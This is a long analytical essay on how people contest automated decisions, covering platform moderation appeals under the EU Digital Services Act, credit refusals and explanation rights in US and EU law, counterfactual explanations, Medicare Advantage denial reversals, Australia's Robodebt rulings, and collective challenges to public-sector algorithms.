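American copyright law is an exception. If a platform removes a video because someone claims to own it, the uploader can send a counter-notice. To keep its legal protection, the platform must then put the video back within 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant goes to court. The claimant therefore has to act to keep the video down, whereas in a European dispute the post stays offline if the platform doesn't respond to the dispute body.

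There are good arguments for the American approach. Platforms remove enormous amounts of spam and harassment, and a lawsuit over each removal would push them, especially small ones, to leave more of it online. The DSA partly answers this objection by using cheap outside bodies instead of courts. But the baker in Ghent may not be much better off if Meta treats the case as it treated most of those that went to User Rights.

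### Bad moderation, good appeals or cheap reversals

Platforms made many mistakes, unless most of the 50 million reversals were themselves errors. But the 30% reversal rate doesn't show how often they get decisions wrong, because it depends on who appeals, as it does for health insurers. At the pace of late 2025, the eight largest platforms would have filed about 2.5 billion statements of reasons over two years, and 165 million appeals would be about 7% of that. The appeal rate for those eight is probably lower, because the 165 million includes appeals at other platforms. With so few decisions appealed, accurate and inaccurate software could both produce a 30% reversal rate.

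Platforms may also reverse more decisions because reversals cost them little. An insurer that reverses a denial may have to pay thousands of dollars for care, while a platform that restores a holiday photo pays almost nothing and keeps a user, so a reviewer in doubt can restore the post. This may explain some of the reversals at Facebook and Instagram, where users could not make an argument and reviewers had little to go on beyond the post. Careless first decisions would also explain them.

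The ease of reversing a decision explains the results of outside disputes less well. When User Rights opens a case, the platform can change its decision before any ruling. This settled more than half of the cases at one platform but only about 2% at another. Restoring a post should take both platforms about the same effort, so the gap probably reflects how much staff time and attention each gives to outside disputes, or how good its first decisions were.

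The Appeals Centre's 59% has a different source of bias. Three civil society groups account for more than 1,000 of the 2,907 disputes in which it reviewed the content, and it overturned the platform in 68% of those groups' disputes. Groups like these look for clear violations and know the rules well. For digiQ, a Slovak group that reported hate speech, the share was 84%. That is good evidence that platforms' systems miss open abuse in a small language, though not an estimate of how often they get Slovak posts wrong. The Centre overturned platforms in only 31% of misinformation disputes about posts they had left up.

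How the bodies are paid may matter too. Users choose which body hears their case, and platforms pay for every case, so a body that often finds for users could attract more work. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fee structure rewards quantity over quality. In the laboratory experiment that influenced the DSA, moderation became more accurate when complainants paid a fee that was refunded only if they won, and the platform paid only if it lost. Under the current system, a platform pays the same for a dispute whether its original decision was right or wrong.

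Sullivan and colleagues draw on their work with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, whose working group on these disputes consists of platforms. Their point about incentives is still sound, but bringing back the fee would not recreate the experiment, where the outcome was binding on the platform. Even €10 might also deter a teenager who wants a post restored, and a body that the platform pays only when users win would have a stronger reason to side with users.

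Regulators could test the bodies by giving several of them the same 200 posts and comparing their answers. To test the platforms, they would need a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. Researchers cannot draw that sample from the public database, because its entries do not identify or reproduce the posts. A regulator could ask each platform for 1,000 randomly chosen posts in every major language from its unappealed decisions, and have reviewers judge them without knowing what the platform had decided.

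## Credit decisions and the right to an explanation

When a lender refuses a loan, usually nobody is obliged to consider the applicant's argument that they would have repaid it. By contrast, an EU user whose post a platform removes can argue on appeal that it broke no rule. Lenders are mostly free to choose their customers, so refused applicants have usually had two narrower rights: to learn the reasons for the refusal and to dispute the data behind them. Neither right includes an appeal against the refusal itself.

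### How a lender reaches a refusal

Credit bureaus collect records from lenders about what people have borrowed and whether they paid on time. The three largest in the United States are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A person's records make up their credit file, and a formula turns the file into a score that estimates how likely they are to repay. Many formulas are weighted sums, with weights based on how past borrowers repaid, though some lenders use more complex machine learning. A lender usually adds details from the application, such as income, and refuses people who fall below its threshold.

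Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores 580 or more on this formula:

score = 700 − 4 × (debt payments as a percentage of income) + 5 × (years of credit history)

Ana earns $4,000 a month and has six years of credit history. Her file shows debt payments of $1,800 a month, or 45% of her income. Her score is 700 − 180 + 30 = 550, and the lender refuses her.

The refusal could be wrong because the data are false. If $600 of those payments are for her former husband's loan, her real payments are 30% of her income, and her score should be 610. The refusal could also be wrong because the formula misjudges accurate data. If the repayment records justify subtracting only three points for each percentage point of debt, her score should be 595. She should have got the loan in both cases, but only the first error is visible in her file.

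A lender can apply its policy correctly and still refuse people who would have repaid. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish a decision that fits the person's true odds from one that fits what the person would have done. If a bank lends only to people with at least a 90% chance of repaying, it will refuse 100 applicants whose true chance is 85%, although about 85 of them would have repaid.

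Wrong credit refusals are harder to count than wrong insurance denials. The auditors who sampled Medicare Advantage denials could compare each request with the coverage rules, but nobody can observe whether a person would have repaid a loan they never received.

### What American law gives a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally give an American lender 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. A lender that refuses must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. But the official commentary on Regulation B does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can cite "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. A notice might say only "excessive obligations in relation to income",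 a phrase from the regulator's sample form.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 applies if the lender used a credit report. The lender must name the bureau and disclose any score it used, and the applicant has 60 days to request a free copy of the file. Anyone can dispute an entry, and the bureau must investigate without charge, normally within 30 days and at most 45. It must correct or delete any entry that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify.

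Even a successful dispute corrects only the credit file. Ana can ask the bureau to send the correction to lenders that received her report in the past six months, but those lenders do not have to reopen her application. She would have to apply again, perhaps at a higher interest rate or after the house she wanted has sold.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator created after the 2008 financial crisis, used to publish its view of what these laws require. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, even if their model makes that difficult. A 2023 circular warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when it did not describe the real one. The agency also issued a circular on how bureaus should investigate disputes, and an opinion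 against matching records to people by name alone.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists all four as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 documents in total, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025). The laws that the guidance interpreted remain in force, so lenders must still give reasons and bureaus must still investigate. The center advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. But lenders now have less cause to expect the regulator to object to vague reasons.

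In April 2026 the CFPB also changed Regulation B. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that the new rule removed all references to disparate impact, discrimination by a policy that looks neutral but harms one group more than others. The change took effect on 21 July. The law firm was unsure whether courts would accept the agency's reading of the Act.

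The change matters if the formula is at fault, but not if Ana's file contains somebody else's loan. Suppose the formula subtracts points for living in certain postcodes where most residents are Black. An applicant could once cite the regulation to argue that the lender had to justify the effect. Now they would have to persuade a court that the Act itself supports that argument.

### How many credit files contain errors

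The best measurement of errors in credit files is more than a decade old. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission sent to Congress in December 2012, 1,001 people checked their files from all three bureaus with a trained helper. About 26% found and disputed at least one error that might affect their score. The bureaus changed at least one file for 21% of participants, and a score changed for 13%. About 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have got them a cheaper loan. If that 5% still held for the roughly 200 million Americans who use credit, about 10 million people would have errors that matter to lenders.

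More recent figures come from volunteers who checked their own files. In a 2021 survey by Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, just over a third of the 5,858 people who checked their files reported an error. In its *Credit Checkup* (2024), the share was 44%. This includes errors in personal information, such as a misspelt name, which may make no difference to a lender. Money Talks News' *Credit Report Errors Are More Common Than You Might Think* reports that 27% found a mistake serious enough to affect their creditworthiness.

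Neither survey was nationally representative, and people who already suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer. But the 2024 survey also missed people who could not check their reports. About 1,100 of the 4,300 who tried never saw them, some because they could not answer the security questions. A person whose file contains a stranger's address may fail a question about previous addresses and so be unable to find the error.

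### Disputes and complaints that change nothing

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had the same problem as Ana on a larger scale. ProPublica (2026) reported that her file showed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her former husband, and that her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed it twice with the three bureaus and then complained to the CFPB in June 2025. All three replied that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing her documents. In December she disputed it again and included a letter in which the loan's account manager stated that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued in January 2026.

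Sheppard knew about the error, had the evidence and used every available route, but her challenge failed at review. Bureaus often handle a dispute by asking the lender that supplied the entry whether it is correct, which amounts to repeating the original check. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million entries. Checking every entry would have left them about 32 seconds for each. The company says it has since hired more staff. Consumer Reports (2024) has asked the bureaus to analyse disputes independently of the lender and to give people a right to appeal the result.

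The bureaus do not publish how often disputes made directly to them succeed. The public record of complaints to the CFPB shows how often a bureau reported "relief", usually a change to the file. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB* (2022), the three bureaus reported relief in nearly 25% of cases in 2019 and less than 2% in 2021, counting only complaints that people had apparently already taken to a bureau. ProPublica's analysis of all complaints found that Experian's rate fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to under 1% in 2025, while TransUnion's had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax showed no similar fall.

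Experian's reversal rate fell too far in a year for more accurate files to explain it, so the rate can reflect the reviewer's conduct as much as the quality of the original decisions. The drops came as the new administration froze most of the CFPB's work. Equifax, by contrast, had agreed in January 2025 to a $15 million settlement that required it to improve its dispute process.

The bureaus attribute much of the problem to illegitimate complaints, many from credit repair firms that charge people to challenge accurate records. Credit reporting complaints to the CFPB rose from about 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025, and the agency blames AI tools and social media influencers as well as credit repair firms. More illegitimate complaints would reduce the relief rate, but they would probably reduce Equifax's too, since people can complain about several companies in one session.

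The agency also points out that the bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. That is compatible with ProPublica's figures, because the total can rise while one company gives almost no relief. The CFPB has a better objection, which is that the bureaus defined relief differently, so part of the difference between them may come from how they labelled outcomes. It has since issued a manual to standardise the definitions.

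Since 4 February 2026, people complaining to the CFPB about their credit reports have had to click through warnings that they must first dispute the error with the credit bureau. The CFPB may not act on a complaint if the dispute is less than 45 days old or still pending, according to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. The credit bureau then has up to 60 days to answer the complaint, so the process can take three and a half months. The CFPB is also considering letting credit bureaus return complaints from people who have not disputed the error first, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026).

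Such a rule needs a reliable record of who has already disputed what. CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) suggests that no such record exists. About 90% of people complaining about errors said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's rate matched or exceeded the rate people reported. These gaps are too wide to come from differences between the complainants. If eligibility for a review depended on the bureaus' own records, someone who had disputed the same entry with all three might get a review from Experian and a returned complaint from TransUnion.

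### The European rulings on credit scores

European law covers the credit decision as well as the credit file. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since the lender had refused the loan.

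The court rejected that argument and held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, which brings the bureau under the data protection rules on decisions made solely by software. Otherwise, the court reasoned, neither company would have to explain itself, because the bureau would have made no decision and the lender would not know how the score worked. But the ruling does not settle how strongly a lender relies on a score when it also looks at income or asks an employee to approve the refusal.

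In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the court addressed what the person must be told. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could require a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

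Under the ruling, a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interest against the company's and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot rule out disclosure of trade secrets in advance, as an Austrian provision had tended to do. A customer may therefore have to wait for a regulator's decision.

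The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive comes closer to an appeal on the merits. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. When a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if staff also take part, the applicant has the right to human intervention from the lender, including a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses someone after an automated assessment must tell them about these rights.

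Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and France did so by ordinance that September. The rules have applied to lenders since 20 November 2026, so there are no figures yet on how many refusals the reviews change. The lender conducts the review itself and can refuse again. The effect of these reviews will depend largely on whether the reviewer considers what the applicant says or just reruns the same score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a further right to explanation.

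### Why counterfactuals suit recourse better

When the Court of Justice suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, it was describing what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. Ana missed the threshold by 30 points, and any of these statements would be true:

- The lender would have approved you if your debt payments were $300 a month lower.
- The lender would have approved you if you earned $800 a month more.
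- The lender would have approved you if you had six more years of credit history.

Either of the first two changes brings Ana's debt payments down to 37.5% of her income, and the third adds 30 points for history. All three explanations are easy to produce and understand. If the file and the formula are right, Ana has recourse, because she knows from the first two what to do before she applies again.

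The three statements help the applicant much less if $600 of the debt payments counted against her belong to her former husband. Only the statement about debt payments would expose the error, because the lender would be telling her that $1,500 was low enough when she pays $1,200. A lender that gave her the statement about income instead might send her looking for overtime to offset a debt she doesn't owe.

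Huang and Grote (2026) make this argument with a similar mortgage case in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They add that the most useful facts for challenging a decision are often ones that nobody can change, such as race or age, which are no use as advice. In one of their examples, an employer would have hired Kenji if he had had one more year of experience or if he had been white. If the employer explained the rejection by the smallest change that would have reversed it, Kenji would learn only about the experience.

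The organisation also has little reason to volunteer the other statement, and the number of possible statements grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. Only testing both changes together reveals the discrimination. Six yes-or-no characteristics give 63 combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

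Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about other common techniques for explaining models. They show mathematically that when an explanation conflicts with common sense, it establishes at most an error somewhere near the case being explained. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This looks absurd and may well reveal a fault in the model, but the fault might affect only people who ask for slightly larger loans, so it does not prove that the model misjudged this applicant.

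The simplest way to catch false data is to show it to the people it describes. Huang and Grote suggest that the bank ask applicants to confirm their records, and rerun the application if they find an error. Ana would only need to read "monthly debt payments: $1,800" to know that something was wrong. The bank would still have to check her correction, since some applicants would deny debts they do owe.

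### Do explanations help people spot errors?

Experiments suggest that an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's factors and weights, and others saw only its prediction. Seeing the weights helped people work out what the model would predict, but it made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

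*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested people who were given AI advice while judging the tone of product reviews or answering law school admission test questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reported five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations helped people reject wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the answer easy to verify.

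These participants were using advice to complete a task, and had no stake in the model being wrong. A refused applicant has a strong motive to look for mistakes and knows their own finances well, so they might find more of them. The results still support giving people explanations they can check against something they know. Ana can compare a list of payments with her bank statements in a few minutes, but she has nothing she can use to check that debt counted for four points per percentage point.

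### Evidence in 168 legal cases

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart surveys 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 about automated decisions in employment, housing, credit, benefits and other fields. Of these, 120 had ended. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 finished cases in which they had obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved, and in one of the 11 in which they had not.

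How detailed the explanation was made almost no difference to the outcome. Challengers who had evidence won more than 90% of the time, whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail, in outline or not at all. The four challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

Stewart also sorted the cases by main obstacle, using the five types of failure that run from getting no reason to winning without a correction. The main obstacle was getting evidence in 126 of the 168 cases, and the lack of any reason in only about 7%. These shares describe only disputes that reached a court or regulator. People who never get a reason may not know they have anything to sue over, so missing reasons are probably a much more common obstacle than the survey suggests.

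Stewart presents the difference in success rates as an association and says it almost certainly reflects selection. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, judges may be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases, and government agencies both obtain evidence and pick cases they expect to win. One person coded all the cases and recoded 50 of them two weeks later to check for consistency, with no second coder. The tables also give conflicting counts, 11 and 13, of finished cases that lacked evidence.

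Stewart's coding rules also create part of the association between having evidence and winning. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having some evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people with specific claims are more likely to win anyway.

Six of the cases with supposedly full access to evidence were lawsuits against online platforms. Courts dismissed all six at an early stage, before the two sides would normally exchange evidence, which weakens Stewart's use of them as proof that evidence is not enough when the law protects the defendant. If they belong in the group without evidence, the results become 101 of 103 with evidence and one of 17 without. The association between evidence and success then looks even stronger, but the survey loses its main support for the claim that challengers with full evidence can still lose.

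The survey also contains little about credit refusals. Its credit and insurance group includes a case about a food delivery company's hidden fees and another about a weapon scanner. The survey supports the modest conclusion that people who challenge automated decisions in court rarely win without evidence about the system.

### What evidence would justify changing a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. One is proof that the data were wrong and that correct data would have changed the decision, which the lender could reject only by doubting its own formula. Ana could prove this with a loan statement in her former husband's name and a new score of 610.

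A credit formula can also leave out relevant information. For example, an applicant with irregular past income may have just signed a permanent contract, which a lender trying to predict repayment has good reason to consider. But the lender may not know how much weight to give a factor it has never scored, so the applicant and a member of staff would have to discuss it. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, applicants can now raise this kind of point.

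Equally accurate credit-scoring models can disagree about the same applicant, because building one involves many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose a lender trained 100 models that were equally accurate overall, and 60 refused Ana while 40 approved her. At least 40 of the models must be wrong about her. Her refusal could still be correct, but it depended heavily on which model the lender happened to pick, so a careful lender would ask a person to look at the case. Lenders do not normally tell applicants about such disagreements, and measuring them would mean training many models instead of one.

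### Letting people query the system

Stewart proposes that people who receive an adverse decision should be able to test the system themselves. They would have 30 days to ask for access, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their own application to the version of the model that assessed them. If a change that ought not to matter altered the result, they could appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. If the organisation had not kept the original model, the presumption would favour the applicant.

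In Stewart's example, a hiring system scores a 58-year-old engineer 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. She would not have learned the effect of that change from any notice of reasons. Huang and Grote also favour repeated queries chosen by the applicant, partly because an organisation could otherwise select the explanations that suit it.

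One objection is that people will use the queries to game the system. Stewart replies that 50 queries explore less than 1% of the possibilities in a typical model, and that American civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of test applicants to landlords since 1968 without ruining the housing market. The 1% figure is less reassuring for simple formulas, because 21 well-chosen queries that return exact scores would reveal all 20 weights and the constant in a weighted sum of 20 factors. Real scorecards are often more complicated, but a group of applicants could pool their queries.

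The harm from revealing a scoring formula would depend on what people can fake. Ana cannot hide a loan that her bank reports to the bureaus, however well she knows the formula. She could exaggerate her income, but lenders can check it against payslips. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, already publishes the approximate weight of each category, including 35% for payment history. In fraud detection, where knowing the rule helps a criminal evade it, Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to run the tests.

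Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because a competitor could use the answers to copy the model, and the answers might reveal information about the people whose records trained it. Huang and Grote accept that protecting privacy means limiting the number of queries, although each query removed makes a person less likely to find the error. A lender could also return only "approve" or "refuse" instead of a score, which would still have shown Ana that her former husband's loan decided the outcome. For disputes about the model itself, regulators could run the tests and see the full scores, much as they can see trade secrets under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

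Organisations could also cheat by using a system that detects tests and behaves better during them than it does with real applicants, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced checks and penalise any difference in behaviour.

People would also need to know what to ask. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant with bipolar disorder who may not realise that the disorder affected his personality test result. They suggest giving people a case worker who knows the model and earlier disputes, much like the helpers who got housing applicants through their appeals. That would cost far more than the queries.

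Stewart expects the testing system to cost less than 10% of what deployment costs, partly because only about 4% of Americans who use credit dispute their files in a year, or about 8 million disputes. That dispute count looks low, since TransUnion alone handled disputes about 38 million entries in 2021, though one dispute can cover several entries. Complaints to the CFPB have also multiplied since then. If credit repair firms could run 50 queries for every client, lenders would need to check who was asking before answering.

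## Whether appeals fix the system or only the case

A borrower who proves that a lender's formula misjudged her may get her loan, while the lender keeps applying the formula to everyone else. An organisation can correct individual decisions for years without starting to fix the rule or model behind them.

Suppose a benefits agency's software contains a faulty rule that wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year. If 100 of them appeal and 80 win, 920 people are still wrongly refused, though the agency's 80% reversal rate may make its appeals system look healthy. If this continues for five years, the agency will have corrected 400 decisions and left 4,600 wrong ones in force. Repairing the rule after the first year would prevent the 4,000 later refusals, but the first 920 people would still go without benefits until the agency reopened their cases. Michigan did both, ending its unchecked fraud findings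 and then reviewing the old ones.

Some reversals don't point to a faulty rule. If a doctor forgot to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal, the insurer may have nothing to fix, so someone has to work out which reversals share a cause.

### What appeals leave out

Hardly anyone appeals against a benefit, visa or loan they should not have received. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which 300 are wrong refusals and 500 are wrong approvals. Appeals might reveal 40 of the wrong refusals and none of the wrong approvals. If staff adjusted the rules using only those 40 cases, each change would loosen them, although most of the errors were wrong approvals. The EU's Digital Services Act partly avoids this problem because people who report a post can appeal when the platform leaves it up. Appeals Centre Europe learned from such appeals that platforms were missing openly abusive posts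 in Slovak.

Appeals also over-represent people who have help. Suppose the 1,000 wrong refusals come from two faults. One affects 200 people who mostly have caseworkers, and 30% of them appeal. The other affects 800 people who mostly have none, and 5% of them appeal. The agency receives 60 appeals about the first fault and 40 about the second. If it first repairs the fault that produces more appeals, it will start with the one that harms a quarter as many people.

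### Six years of reversals in Medicare Advantage

Landau and colleagues hoped that individual challenges would also expose systemic errors. Medicare Advantage offers a test, because KFF has compiled the data insurers reported for each year since 2019.

| Year | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.7% | 7.5% | 81.6% |
| 2020 | 5.6% | 10.2% | 81.4% |
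| 2021 | 5.8% | 10.6% | 81.3% |
| 2022 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 83.2% |
| 2023 | 6.4% | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |

Insurers overturned about 129,000 denials on appeal in 2019 and about 380,000 in 2024. Assuming that reviewers decided correctly, if insurers had learned enough from these reversals to halve the number of wrong denials, and nothing else had changed, the reversal rate should have fallen from about 81% to about 68%. The rate barely changed. Insurers also denied more requests, about 10 for every 100 members in 2019 and 12 in 2024.

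The pattern began before the period the table covers. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* reports that insurers overturned about 216,000 of their own denials a year between 2014 and 2016, counting denials of payment as well as prior authorisation.

Centene, one of the largest insurers, denied 9.5% of requests in 2022 and overturned 95.3% of the denials that people appealed. That overturn rate gave it good reason to examine why it was denying requests, but in 2024, according to KFF, it denied a larger share, 12.3%, and overturned 95.5% of the denials that people appealed.

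Appeals did not fail more often as their number grew, although they should have if the people with the strongest cases had appealed first. So either many of the denials that nobody appeals could also be overturned, or insurers concede almost anything that people contest.

Insurers may still have learned from appeals, correcting some faults while introducing others, which yearly totals would not show. If the main cause is missing paperwork, the reversals are weaker evidence about the insurers' judgement, though six years should have been long enough to ask doctors for the right documents. KFF's 67% for 2025 is close to what halving wrong denials would produce, but it is not comparable with the earlier years.

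The industry says the figures are out of date. Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, responded to the inspector general's findings on nursing facilities by pointing out that insurers had since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorisations across all markets, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. That spares many patients a wait, but if insurers stop checking the requests they nearly always approve, the wrong denials of other requests remain. An insurer that denies eight of 100 requests and then stops checking 15 that it always approved will still deny eight of the remaining 85.

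AIR's *Medicare Advantage Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Policy Options* (2026) reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates these insurers, will drop the measures on appeals from its star ratings starting in 2029, partly because insurers already score well on them. This will remove one existing incentive for insurers. AIR, a research organisation, suggests that CMS could fine insurers whose denial or reversal rates are too high. Fines for reversals could backfire, because an insurer can lower its reversal rate either by denying fewer valid requests or by rejecting more valid appeals.

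### Robodebt's unpublished rulings

Tribunal members repeatedly told Australia's Department of Human Services that its method, averaging income, did not prove a debt. The department therefore could not argue, as insurers can, that a reversal reveals little about its rules. Between 2016 and 2022, members questioned the use of averaged income in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* by Kyrou (2024), then the tribunal's president.

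The first tier of the tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions, and each decision settled only the debt in dispute. The department never appealed to the second tier, where the tribunal would usually have published the result.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging tax data could not prove a debt. Before deciding, he had asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions left two questions unanswered. Afterwards the department concluded that it had no grounds to appeal, but it did not mention the ruling in later cases. In May 2018 it received an internal recommendation not to appeal another decision, because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

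The department justified continuing on the grounds that some tribunal members had accepted averaging. Disagreement among reviewers can be a fair reason to keep a rule after one defeat. But The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission found the 114 favourable decisions, unlike Carney's, had not considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful. Carney's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (AUSPUBLAW, 2018) made the problem public and criticised the government for neither appealing against the rulings nor defending its legal argument before the tribunal, but the scheme ran for another 19 months.

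Some of the people responsible for appeals did not know about the rulings either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, though the branch had other work. Even if staff had read them all, the pattern would have been easy to miss unless somebody recorded why the department kept losing, because the 431 rulings were well under 1% of the tribunal's decisions over the period.

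Carney estimated that the tribunal dealt with only five in every 10,000 of the unlawful debts, according to the University of Sydney (2023).

In October 2024, Australia replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, under a law passed in response to Robodebt. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must normally consider in similar cases. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing. The law also restored the Administrative Review Council, a watchdog that the government stopped funding in the budget that introduced Robodebt.

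Kyrou argued that a tribunal with these powers would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017, more than two years before the scheme ended. Kyrou acknowledged that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle, much as it later tried to end the *Masterton* case. The president could still have reported the pattern to ministers, who would have had to decide whether to act on it.

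### Challenges that changed a system

Individual complaints sometimes lead to wider fixes. Carlissa Caudill's case and others like it led TennCare to change its checks. The change was cheap, and nobody in the agency had much reason to defend the old practice.

People can also challenge the system itself, usually as a group. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an algorithm or AI project. It selected well-documented cases from an incident database, earlier research and the news, so it shows how prominent disputes unfold but not how often challengers win.

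Challenges succeeded fastest when the harm was obvious, its source was clear and the organisation had an alternative ready. In 2020, when the pandemic closed exam halls, a statistical formula helped to set British students' A-level grades, which decide university places. The prime minister called the results "robust" and "dependable", but students protested and the government soon replaced the formula with teachers' assessments. This fixed both the system and the individual grades, including those of students who had not complained. Receiving their results on the same day also helped, because students could compare them.

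In Arkansas, a rule-based algorithm set the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, and it substantially cut the hours of nearly half of recipients. The state defended the algorithm as more objective than human assessors and emphasised the people whose hours had risen. It argued that recipients who sued should first have used its own appeals process, but the state's supreme court disagreed. The state offered back pay and individual adjustments but resisted an audit of the algorithm. It abandoned the system after lawsuits and a public outcry.

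Idaho claimed that its formula for setting Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret. People whose budgets the formula had cut argued that they had been given no real chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a commitment from the state to replace the formula. By 2026, about 14 years after the dispute began, the state had still not fully done so.

Organisations in the study also denied responsibility. Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, argued that only the employers using the software could be liable for discrimination, but the court rejected this. Pi and colleagues describe other organisations that denied or played down the harm, restricted who could challenge them, defended the algorithm, withheld evidence, or made small concessions and delayed the rest.

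Small concessions are the hardest to object to, because the person who receives one is better off. Arkansas's back pay and the zeroed debt in Robodebt both gave challengers money they were owed while protecting the rule from scrutiny. Such a concession costs little compared with changing a rule that saves the organisation money on everyone else, so an organisation with billions at stake is unlikely to change the rule because it lost a few appeals. South Africa's Treasury, for example, defended the bank check partly on cost.

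### Finding the cause behind the reversals

An organisation that wants to learn from appeals needs to log the cause of each reversal, such as the rule applied, the database consulted, or the contractor who made the first decision. In the earlier example, this log would list 80 reversals under the same rule, while a log of outcomes alone would leave them scattered among thousands of others. The Royal Commission recommended something similar for Australia, asking the agency to identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials.

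Regulators need the same detail. In June 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual prior authorisation requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved. Its own analysis of such data found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of those from everyone else. The insurers' totals had hidden this difference, and it could have gone unnoticed even if every resident had appealed and won. The inspector general also asked CMS to address whatever was going wrong in the first reviews rather than rely on appeals to correct it.

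CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists the recommendation on request data as open and expects an update on 7 December 2026. CMS has announced a voluntary pilot to collect more detailed data and plans to make this reporting mandatory from the 2027 plan year, but KFF does not expect the data to be available for several years. A separate rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would make insurers publish the number of requests and appeals behind their percentages, though not by type of service.

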